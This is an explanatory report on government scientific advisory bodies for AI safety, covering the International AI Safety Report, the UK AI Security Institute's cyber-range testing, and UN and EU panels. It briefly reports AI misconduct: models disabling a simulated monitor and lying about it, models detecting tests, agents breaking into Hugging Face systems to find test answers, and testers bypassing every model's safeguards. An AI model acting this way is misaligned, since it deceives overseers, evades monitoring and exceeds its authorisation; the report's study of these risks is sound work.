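# Scientific Advisory Bodies on AI Safety and How They Inform Governments

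## What scientific advisory bodies on AI are, and how they arose

A scientific advisory body on artificial intelligence (AI) is a group of experts that governments have set up to assess the evidence about advanced AI and report it to decision-makers. This report covers six: the International AI Safety Report (the International Report), which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs; the AI Security Institute in Britain; its counterpart in the United States; a network that joins these two to similar offices elsewhere; a scientific panel at the United Nations; and another that advises the European Union. All six date from November 2023 or later. None can pass laws or fine companies, so their influence depends on whether people with those powers act on their findings.

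### What the bodies study

These bodies focus mainly on general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is.

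The risks fall roughly into four groups, and the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 gave examples of each. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with AI's help. The panel cited criminals' use of AI systems in cyberattacks, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. Malfunction is unintended harm. The panel linked chatbots that reinforce whatever a user already believes to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Loss of control would mean AI systems acting against people's wishes in ways that people could not reliably correct. The panel cited growing evidence of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) violating instructions. Effects on society are harms too diffuse to trace to one incident, such as the loss of public trust caused by large amounts of cheaply produced persuasive content, an example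 in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

The evidence is uneven. Cyberattacks and mental health cases have already happened, but experts disagree about how close the more serious dangers are. Some who worked on the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) thought these dangers were decades away, while others thought they could arrive within a few years.

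AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Bengio's experts call this the evidence dilemma. The UN panel described much the same problem in July 2026, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), though this is hardly independent confirmation, since Bengio co-chairs that panel too. The panel also found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the newest models themselves, according to The Standard.

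### Four different jobs

It is easy to run together four jobs that have little in common in practice: synthesising research, testing models, setting standards and regulating.

Synthesis means reading the published research and judging what it supports. This is the work of the International Report and the UN panel. More than 100 independent experts guided the 2026 edition of the International Report, and its writers had full discretion over the content.

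Testing, or evaluation, means running a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The British and American institutes do this, often before a developer releases the model. Some facts can be learned only by testing. In December 2025, for instance, the British institute reported that the time its testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, though they still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried. The figure appears in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that houses the institute.

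A standard is an agreed, written way of doing something, such as running a test so that two laboratories get comparable results. The American centre is part of NIST, the US government's measurement agency, and helps companies develop voluntary standards. The network also works on shared methods, and in July 2026 it published a best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Developers can ignore such guidance unless a law or contract requires them to follow it.

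None of the six bodies is a regulator, which makes and enforces rules that others must obey. In the EU, that is the job of the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities, which apply the AI Act. According to the Commission, the EU panel advises them on how to classify and evaluate models.

In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute, a story LBC covered in *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just the previous week, ahead of its release. Both accounts can be true, because the institute is a tester rather than a regulator and tests only what developers agree to show it.

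The boundaries do shift. The American centre now plays a part in the Trump administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In Britain, Downing Street promised in late 2026 that the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion by the G20, the group of the largest economies.

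### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, a year after the launch of ChatGPT. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU backed a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or a failure of control, and were particularly worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They held that the developers of such models bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which might differ between countries. To help build that understanding, they resolved to support an international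 research network.

The summit led to new efforts to gather evidence, but officials did not try to agree on enforceable limits, as Perrigo (2023) noted in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*. Sunak announced that Bengio would chair a report on the state of the science and that a British task force would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. US Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American institute the same week. Sunak also said that companies would give governments early access to their models for testing, but he did not explain whether this meant access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or only the ability to send it queries.

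A much smaller group endorsed the plans for testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants, but not China. Some attendees were critical of the summit. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo that industry had captured the conversation, and Vidushi Marda, a delegate based in Bangalore, asked why the civil society groups present were mostly British and American. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, was more favourable. He thought that such summits lay groundwork and that policy is made elsewhere.

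The groundwork took about a year to turn into an organisation. At the Seoul summit, on 21 May 2024, governments released a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. Building on that statement, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) lists its priorities as research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of poorer countries. The first full edition of the International Report followed in January 2025, in time for the February summit in Paris, where Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration.

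Separately, UN members committed in 2024 to creating a scientific panel on AI, as part of an agreement on digital policy called the Global Digital Compact. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting at which the panel presents its findings. Both cover only non-military AI. The second full edition of the International Report appeared in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit. In July 2026 governments, companies, academics and civil society groups met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue, where they had the UN panel's preliminary report to consider. The next Dialogue will be in New York in 2027.

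The word "Safety" was dropped from the names of both the summits and the testing bodies. Bletchley was an AI Safety Summit, Paris an AI Action Summit and New Delhi an AI Impact Summit. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. By October 2026 the American body was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Older documents use the earlier names for these same three organisations.

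### Binding and non-binding

A text is binding if it creates a legal duty. Statutes do this, as do treaties in force, for the states that have joined them. The AI Act is binding, but the Bletchley Declaration is not, as shown by its wording, in which the governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". The Declaration does not legally require developers to disclose their test plans, and developers did not promise in it to do so.

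The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the UN panel, but it uses the word "requires" only for candidates for the panel, who must disclose their conflicts of interest. It only encourages states and companies to help. The panel may not tell them what to do, because its yearly report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

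Non-binding texts can still have effects, as the International Report and the network both grew out of promises that no court could have enforced. However, a government can abandon such a promise without legal consequences.

| Body | Who set it up | Who sits on it | What it produces | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Report | British government, at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | Bengio as chair; independent writers; over 100 expert advisers, some of them nominees of governments and international organisations | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | None |
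| UK institute | British government, 2023 | Government staff, over 100 of them technical | Model tests, research, advice to ministers | None to compel access to models |
| US centre | US government, announced 2023 | Staff of a Commerce Department unit | Model tests, help with voluntary standards | Voluntary agreements with developers, under its 2025 remit |
| The network | Institutes and offices of nine countries and the European Commission, 2024 | The same ten members | Shared testing practice, joint exercises | None |
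| UN panel | UN General Assembly, 2025 | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years | One summary report a year, plus thematic briefs | None |
| EU panel | European Commission under the AI Act; members appointed June 2026 | 60 independent experts serving for two years | Advice to the AI Office and national authorities | Can issue a formal alert, which the AI Office must consider |

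### Three ways in which research informs government

A body without legal power can still matter, and the usual starting point for explaining how is Carol Weiss's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). Weiss, who had worked extensively with the US government, set out seven meanings of "using research". She thought that social scientists who understood them would have more influence on policy and feel less disappointed by the limits of their influence. Later scholars have mostly worked with three, which *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* calls instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use.

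Instrumental use, the kind most people have in mind, is when a finding settles a particular decision. The EU panel's alert is meant to be used this way. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The Commission appointed the panel's members only in June 2026, so this example shows only how the process is designed to work.

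In conceptual use, which Weiss called enlightenment, research changes how officials see a problem, and any decision comes later and less directly. On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute said it believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It is hard to say how much of his view came from the institute, since 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also credits his conversations with the heads of AI companies. He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI at the same time, which suggests that a change of outlook can quickly start to turn into decisions.

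In symbolic use, by contrast, policymakers decide first and then use research to justify the decision. The renaming of the British institute in February 2025 may be an example. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle presented the new name alongside the institute's work on weapons and cyberattacks and said that "our research" showed the risks to be clear. Such research is a good reason to study weapons and cyberattacks but a much weaker reason to prefer the word "security" to "safety", and Kyle said in DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work would not change. A defender could answer that the new name described the existing work better. Symbolic use is difficult to prove because, as the review *Looking both ways* points out, policymakers may not admit to it or even notice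 that they are doing it, so an outsider has to guess at their motives.

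## The International AI Safety Report

The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out on 3 February 2026 with 220 pages and 1,451 references. Few ministers will read all of it, and fewer will check the references, so they have to trust the people who reviewed the research. Whether that trust is justified depends largely on who chose those people and who could overrule them.

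### How an edition is made

The governments at Bletchley Park gave the mandate, and the British government then commissioned Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (the best-known prize in computing), to carry it out. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure. Officials wrote its rules for the first report and planned to review them before any later one. In July 2025, after work on the second edition had begun, the government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* still referred readers to these rules. The process described in the second edition is consistent with them.

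Bengio, who chairs the report, makes the final decisions on its scope, writers and content, down to the wording. Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025. After consulting widely, his team narrowed the subject to what they call emerging risks, meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

A team of just over 30 people then writes the text. In 2026, lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl ran the drafting with three chapter leads, and most of the other writers came from universities and research groups. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then combine these into a single draft and send it to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and the Expert Advisory Panel. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members. In 2026 the senior researchers included Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu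 and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and the companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers consider the comments and act on them "where appropriate", and they and Bengio decide when that is.

Under the rules, the panel meets at least twice while a report is being prepared, and Bengio and the secretariat try to bring members to a consensus. If members cannot agree, Bengio decides. Members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

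Governments can therefore comment on the report but not veto its contents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the panel gave "technical feedback only". A government's nominee can point out an error, suggest a missing study or object that a sentence goes further than the evidence, but neither the nominee nor the government can delete the sentence. In the big climate assessments, by contrast, governments approve the summaries line by line. Bengio's arrangement prevents states from watering down findings that embarrass them or their companies, but it also means that no state has agreed to the findings. A minister who dislikes one can correctly reply that it belongs to Bengio's experts, since under the disclaimer at the front, the text need not represent the views of any government that supported it, or even those of Bengio himself.

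Britain has a larger role than the others. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from the Office of the Chair, places the secretariat inside the UK institute, where it provides "operational support". Nine of the institute's staff worked on the 2026 edition, along with five from Mila, the Quebec research institute to which Bengio belongs. Under the rules, the secretariat handles the recruitment of writers, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It can advise Bengio on whom to appoint, but he decides. The institute is also one of the report's sources, since the chapter on loss of control reproduces its measurements of how well models perform the steps needed to copy themselves onto new computers. No evidence has emerged that officials distorted the text, though readers would have to take it partly on trust that they did not.

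The International AI Safety Report is not allowed to recommend policies. It can describe a measure and assess how well the measure works, but it cannot tell anyone to adopt it. The section on biological weapons is an example. Many AI tools for biology are free for anyone to download, and some could help a person design a toxin. The report sets out the choice between restricting these tools and supporting them for the sake of medicine, without recommending either.

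### The editions and the governments behind them

Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024. Under the rules, the fuller version was due in the last quarter of that year, but it came out in January 2025. In October 2025 the team issued a shorter Key Update under the series title, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Bengio explained in the foreword that a yearly report could not keep up with the field, which sometimes changed significantly within weeks. A second Key Update followed in November. The full edition of February 2026 appears to be the latest publication in the series.

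The list of governments behind the report has hardly changed, except that the United States is no longer on it. In July 2025 the British notice on the *International AI Safety Report* listed 30 countries on the advisory panel, together with the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, held the American seat. Bengio's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 29 countries, and a comparison of the two lists shows that China is on both and only the United States is missing from the second.

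The United States did not back the second edition. When it came out, Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the contents or were withdrawing from international efforts in general, as the country had done with the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. Their refusal had little effect on the text, since no government's signature was needed to publish it. But the government that has distanced itself from the findings is also the one best placed to act on them, because most of the leading AI developers are American.

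A government's "backing" of the report means only that it nominated someone to comment and let its name appear. The nominees include Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for China, the chief science adviser for Canada, and the chief technology officer of Sony for Japan. Their only other job is to promote the findings at home, which is the report's most direct route to policymakers. Australia's government, for example, has a web page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that summarises the findings and names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency.

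### What the 2026 edition found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers evidence up to December 2025, and newer models have since overtaken some of it. At that point, AI agents succeeded about 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person half an hour. A year earlier, they reached that success rate only on tasks that take under ten minutes. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The report calls these abilities "jagged" because the same kinds of system miscounted objects in a picture, and a pop-up advertisement could throw an agent off its task. Performance was also worse outside the English-speaking world. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

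On misuse, the International AI Safety Report was most confident about cybercrime. Criminals and state-backed groups were already using AI in their operations, and one developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a break-in. The evidence on biological weapons was more indirect. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, and several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a weapon. Answering questions about a procedure is different from carrying it out, and the report concluded that larger studies of what novices can do with AI's help were badly needed. Such studies are expensive, and in some countries running one might be illegal.

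The International AI Safety Report classifies loss of control as a malfunction. For it to happen, an AI system would need the ability to undermine human oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The report judges that systems at the end of 2025 lacked the necessary abilities, though early signs of them had appeared in laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some switched off a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about having done so.

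A related finding is that some models had begun to tell when they were being tested. For instance, o3 wrote in its working notes that a strange task might really be a check on its behaviour. A model that behaves differently under test can look safer than it is. This adds to the "evaluation gap", the report's term for the tendency of pre-release test results to be a poor guide to how a system performs in ordinary use. The models' ability to detect tests is probably the edition's most awkward finding for governments, several of which have just set up institutes to run such tests.

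According to the International AI Safety Report, about 60% of jobs in advanced economies involve tasks that AI could affect. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between a job's exposure to AI and overall employment, but several others found falling employment among people early in their careers in the most exposed occupations. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most of these efforts were voluntary. In the report's view, no single safeguard was reliable enough, and developers got better protection by layering several.

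### How the writers express doubt

A synthesis is only useful if readers can tell the firm findings from the tentative ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this distinction in its chapter on cyberattacks. It calls the evidence that attackers use AI strong, but leaves open whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe, because better detection could also explain the rising numbers. It says AI has "very likely" contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, while its contribution to data theft looks limited and secondary to other causes.

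Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report tries to explain why. Some researchers think that loss of control could end in human extinction, while others find the idea implausible. The report attributes this to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Economists also disagree about jobs, in large part because they have different views on whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than a person. Explaining these disagreements is more helpful to governments than only reporting them, because it shows which future evidence should change their minds.

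The International AI Safety Report rarely gives numerical probabilities. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction. For the period to 2030, the report uses four OECD scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It treats all four as plausible but gives no probabilities, so officials can use it to prepare for each scenario but not to decide how much to spend on each.

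### The evidence dilemma

The stated purpose of the International AI Safety Report is to help governments with the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early and waiting for more evidence. A small example with invented numbers shows what that choice depends on.

Suppose a government suspects that a new kind of model will help criminals do £100 million of damage, and a rule costing £10 million would prevent all of it. If the government waits a year, it will know for certain whether the danger is real. But if it is, criminals will have done £60 million of damage by then, and the government will still have to pay for the rule to prevent the rest. Waiting therefore costs £70 million if the danger is real and nothing if it is not, while acting now costs £10 million either way. The two options have the same expected cost when the chance of real danger is one in seven, or about 14%. At any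 higher chance, the government should act now, even if it will probably turn out to have wasted its money.

The case for early action is weaker if officials write a rule before anyone understands the problem, because the rule may not work well. If the early rule prevents only half of the damage, acting now costs £10 million plus a further £50 million if the danger is real, and the break-even point rises from 14% to 50%. The case is stronger if the damage happens sooner. If criminals would do £90 million of the damage during the year of waiting, rather than £60 million, the break-even point for the same half-effective rule falls to 20%.

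The right decision depends on how likely the danger is, how well the available measures work and how fast the technology is moving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers a good deal on the last two but often little on the first, at least for the gravest risks. It gives no figure for the likelihood of loss of control and says only that expert opinion varies greatly.

One way to ease the dilemma is through "if-then" commitments, in which a developer decides in advance what it will do if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, drew attention to them in his foreword. The developer prepares now and takes the expensive measure only if evidence of the ability appears. This depends on tests that would detect the ability in time, so the evaluation gap is a serious problem for this approach.

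### How one finding aged

The pace of progress is also the subject on which the edition is most measurably out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relied on work by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. The length of task that agents could complete with an 80% success rate had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. The report projected that, if the trend held, agents would manage software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030.

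Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. In May 2026, the UK institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put it at 4.2 months for the same 80% measure. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave roughly four months. Over a year, doubling every seven months multiplies a quantity by about 3.3, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 8. The table starts from the edition's figure of half an hour at the end of 2025.

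| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Task length after one year | About 1 hour 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| Agents reach tasks of one working day (8 hours) | April 2028 | April 2027 |
| Agents reach tasks of one working week (40 hours) | August 2029 | January 2028 |

A government using the slower figure would expect agents capable of a week's work about a year and a half later than one using the faster figure.

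The seven-month figure was a defensible average over six years, but progress had sped up towards the end of that period. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published on 29 January 2026, gave a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024, using a 50% success rate. The edition came out five days later, too late to use these results, and a correction in March lowered some of the recent values. METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than about 16 hours, a length the best models had reached by the spring, so no one can be sure that the four-month pace has continued. Still, a reader who took the headline figure as a description of current progress would have underestimated its speed, which the Key Updates exist to prevent.

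### Criticisms and replies

The most substantial outside criticism came before the first full edition. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues credited the project with accomplishing a great deal quickly but found its scope narrow, its set of stakeholders limited and its initial mandate short. The mandate has since expanded to cover a series of reports, but the complaints about scope and participation need more discussion.

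The report's scope moved closer to what critics wanted in 2025, then further away in 2026. The 2025 edition covered a wide range of harms, and Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* lists environmental impact, copyright infringement and loss of privacy among them. The 2026 edition dropped all three, along with bias. Bengio replies that careful synthesis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that other assessments, above all the UN panel's, can cover the rest. This is a reasonable division of labour, but the UN panel did not publish even a preliminary report until July 2026, five months after the 2026 edition. A minister whose main briefing on AI is about weapons and loss of control may also conclude that biased hiring software is a minor issue, although the report contains no such judgement.

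The choice of authors raises a similar difficulty. Bengio appoints the writers, and he has warned publicly for years that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Several of the writers work for organisations devoted to AI safety, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. This gives sceptics a reason to worry. One of them, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has dismissed warnings like Bengio's as nonsense. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes prominent doubters among its contributors. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, have argued together that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies. Their influence is visible in the passages on how long hospitals and small firms take to adopt new tools.

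The defence is weaker on geography. Almost every writer whose affiliation is given in the edition works in North America or Europe. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, appears to be the only exception. The advisory panel is far more varied, with members from countries including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia, but they comment on a draft written by others, which is a much smaller role than choosing its contents.

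Critics also say the report's wording is too cautious. "Some experts" could mean half the field or a handful of people, and an official who repeatedly reads that a risk "remains uncertain" may decide to do nothing. Defenders usually reply that the caution reflects the evidence, and that a bolder text would not have kept the support of both China and the European Union.

The edition had found no reports of AI systems carrying out a complete cyberattack on their own in the real world. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents taking part in an internal security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the test's answers. Nobody had told them to break in. In September, the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reported that Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN panel, said the three conditions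 for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The International AI Safety Report was not necessarily wrong in February. It defined loss of control as a situation in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and people did stop the Hugging Face attack. The UN panel used a lower threshold, which is met when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, so part of the apparent change comes from the difference in definitions. But the report's finding that AI had not carried out a complete attack was out of date within six months, and more careful wording would not have prevented that. The report's publication schedule seems a bigger problem than its caution.

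The last criticism is that the report can only synthesise published evidence, which for the newest models often comes from their developers. The figure of 80–90% automation in the November 2025 break-in came from the company whose models the attacker had used, and the accounts of why developers added safeguards against biological weapons came from those developers. Companies may leave out what embarrasses them or exaggerate what makes their products look powerful. The report's rules partly address this by requiring writers to use only high-quality sources and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. They still allow sources that have not been peer reviewed, because waiting for journals would make the report even more out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also marks references to documents such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's own model reports with an asterisk, which helps readers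 see how much of a passage rests on them.

An asterisk cannot reveal information that a company has withheld, however. The International AI Safety Report says that outsiders know too little about how developers build and test their most advanced models, and that they know least about the models companies use only internally. To learn more, a government has to examine the models itself, as Britain does through the UK institute.

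## How the UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models

The AI Security Institute, or AISI, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, in fields including chemistry, biology and cyberattacks. Its cyber work is the clearest example of how a government test runs from start to finish. One model it tested is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and the institute tested before its release.

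### Getting access to a model

The AI Security Institute (AISI) focuses on systems that seem likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability, as it explained in October 2024. It cannot require laboratories to give it access to their systems. The major laboratories do so under voluntary agreements, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*.

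The institute has more access to a model than a customer does. Developers usually add filters that block dangerous requests, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that a trusted testing partner can switch these off. The institute does this to find out what the model can do without them.

In return, the institute looks for weaknesses that companies can fix before the public starts using a model, as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told DSIT. The institute can also bring national security knowledge to the tests.

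The drawback of a voluntary arrangement is that the developer controls what the institute sees. A company can withhold a model, as Anthropic reportedly did in September 2026. It can also provide a version that turns out to be weaker than a later one, without meaning to mislead anyone. After the institute published its first results for Mythos Preview, it received a newer version of the model, which did better on both of the institute's simulated networks. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and the version people end up using may be more capable.

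### Building the tasks and timing people

The simplest cyber tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve hidden text. The institute sorts them by difficulty, from tasks for a technically minded beginner to tasks for an expert. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

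Each of these challenges tests one skill, whereas a real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines. To measure whether a model can carry out such a series of steps, the institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where experts have planted a sequence of weaknesses. The American security company SpecterOps helped to design and build them, according to the institute's statement on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The range called "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and has 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network and has to reach sensitive data in a protected database. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours.

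The institute uses human completion times like this one to track progress over several years. It gives each of its self-contained cyber tasks a human completion time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then calculates the length of task, in human time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability, as METR does for software. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

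The institute plots these lengths for the best model at each date to estimate how fast they are growing. In November 2025 it estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend.

If the experts had overestimated how long every task takes a person by the same proportion, all the lengths would be too long but the doubling time would not change. Errors that affect only the long tasks are more serious, and the evidence is weakest for those tasks. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the institute has few human timings for them. The number of models is also small, although leaving out any one of them keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

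A bigger problem is that the tasks have become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt, and the longest takes a person only 12 hours. AISI therefore could not determine how long a task the model could handle, or whether the two new models reflected a faster trend or a one-off jump.

### Drawing out a model's best performance

A model's score depends heavily on how testers run it. On its own, a model only produces text, so the institute connects it to software that lets it use a computer with standard security tools, receive the results and choose its next action. Testers also limit how much the model can read and write, measured in tokens (fragments of words). A higher limit lets the model explore longer and gives it more chance to recover from mistakes.

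On The Last Ones, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. That is more text than a model can process at once, so the software condenses earlier parts of the run, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes. Mythos Preview made more progress with larger budgets, up to the limit, and the institute expected that it would have done better still with more tokens.

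For its trend estimates, by contrast, the institute allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. It knows that this understates what the best models can do, but without the limit, recent models succeed too often for it to calculate a length. The limit also makes results from different years comparable. It is a sensible choice for measuring change, but officials should not read the resulting lengths as the most a model can manage. The trend itself also depends partly on the limit, since the institute found in mid-2026 that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

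### Scoring the runs

The institute runs each model several times because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. It counts completed attempts and records how far each attempt got. The 32 steps of The Last Ones fall into nine milestones for this purpose, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Partial progress helps compare models when few of them finish. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

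Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the whole range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The newer version completed it in 6 of 10, but ten attempts are too few to conclude that it was twice as good. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each result, which covers the underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The table also includes two later results from a harder range called "Zero Energy".

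| Model and range | Completed attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap heavily. If both versions were equally good and completed nine of their 20 combined attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more completions about 37% of the time. The institute would have needed roughly 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

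The newer version was probably better, judging by its results on the institute's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a network with industrial control systems. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version never did.

The evidence is much stronger for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model with a 74% success rate would complete 12 attempts in a row less than 3% of the time, so Astra's true rate on Zero Energy was probably higher. But the interval covers only the variation between attempts on one simulated network, and no statistical method can use those attempts alone to estimate a success rate for companies in general.

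### A test that the institute expected to last

After Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones, the institute needed harder ranges, because a range that the best models can complete no longer distinguishes between them. It built these in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cybersecurity. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and a model succeeds if it gains administrator-level control of the research systems.

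Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no planted route to the goal. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported.

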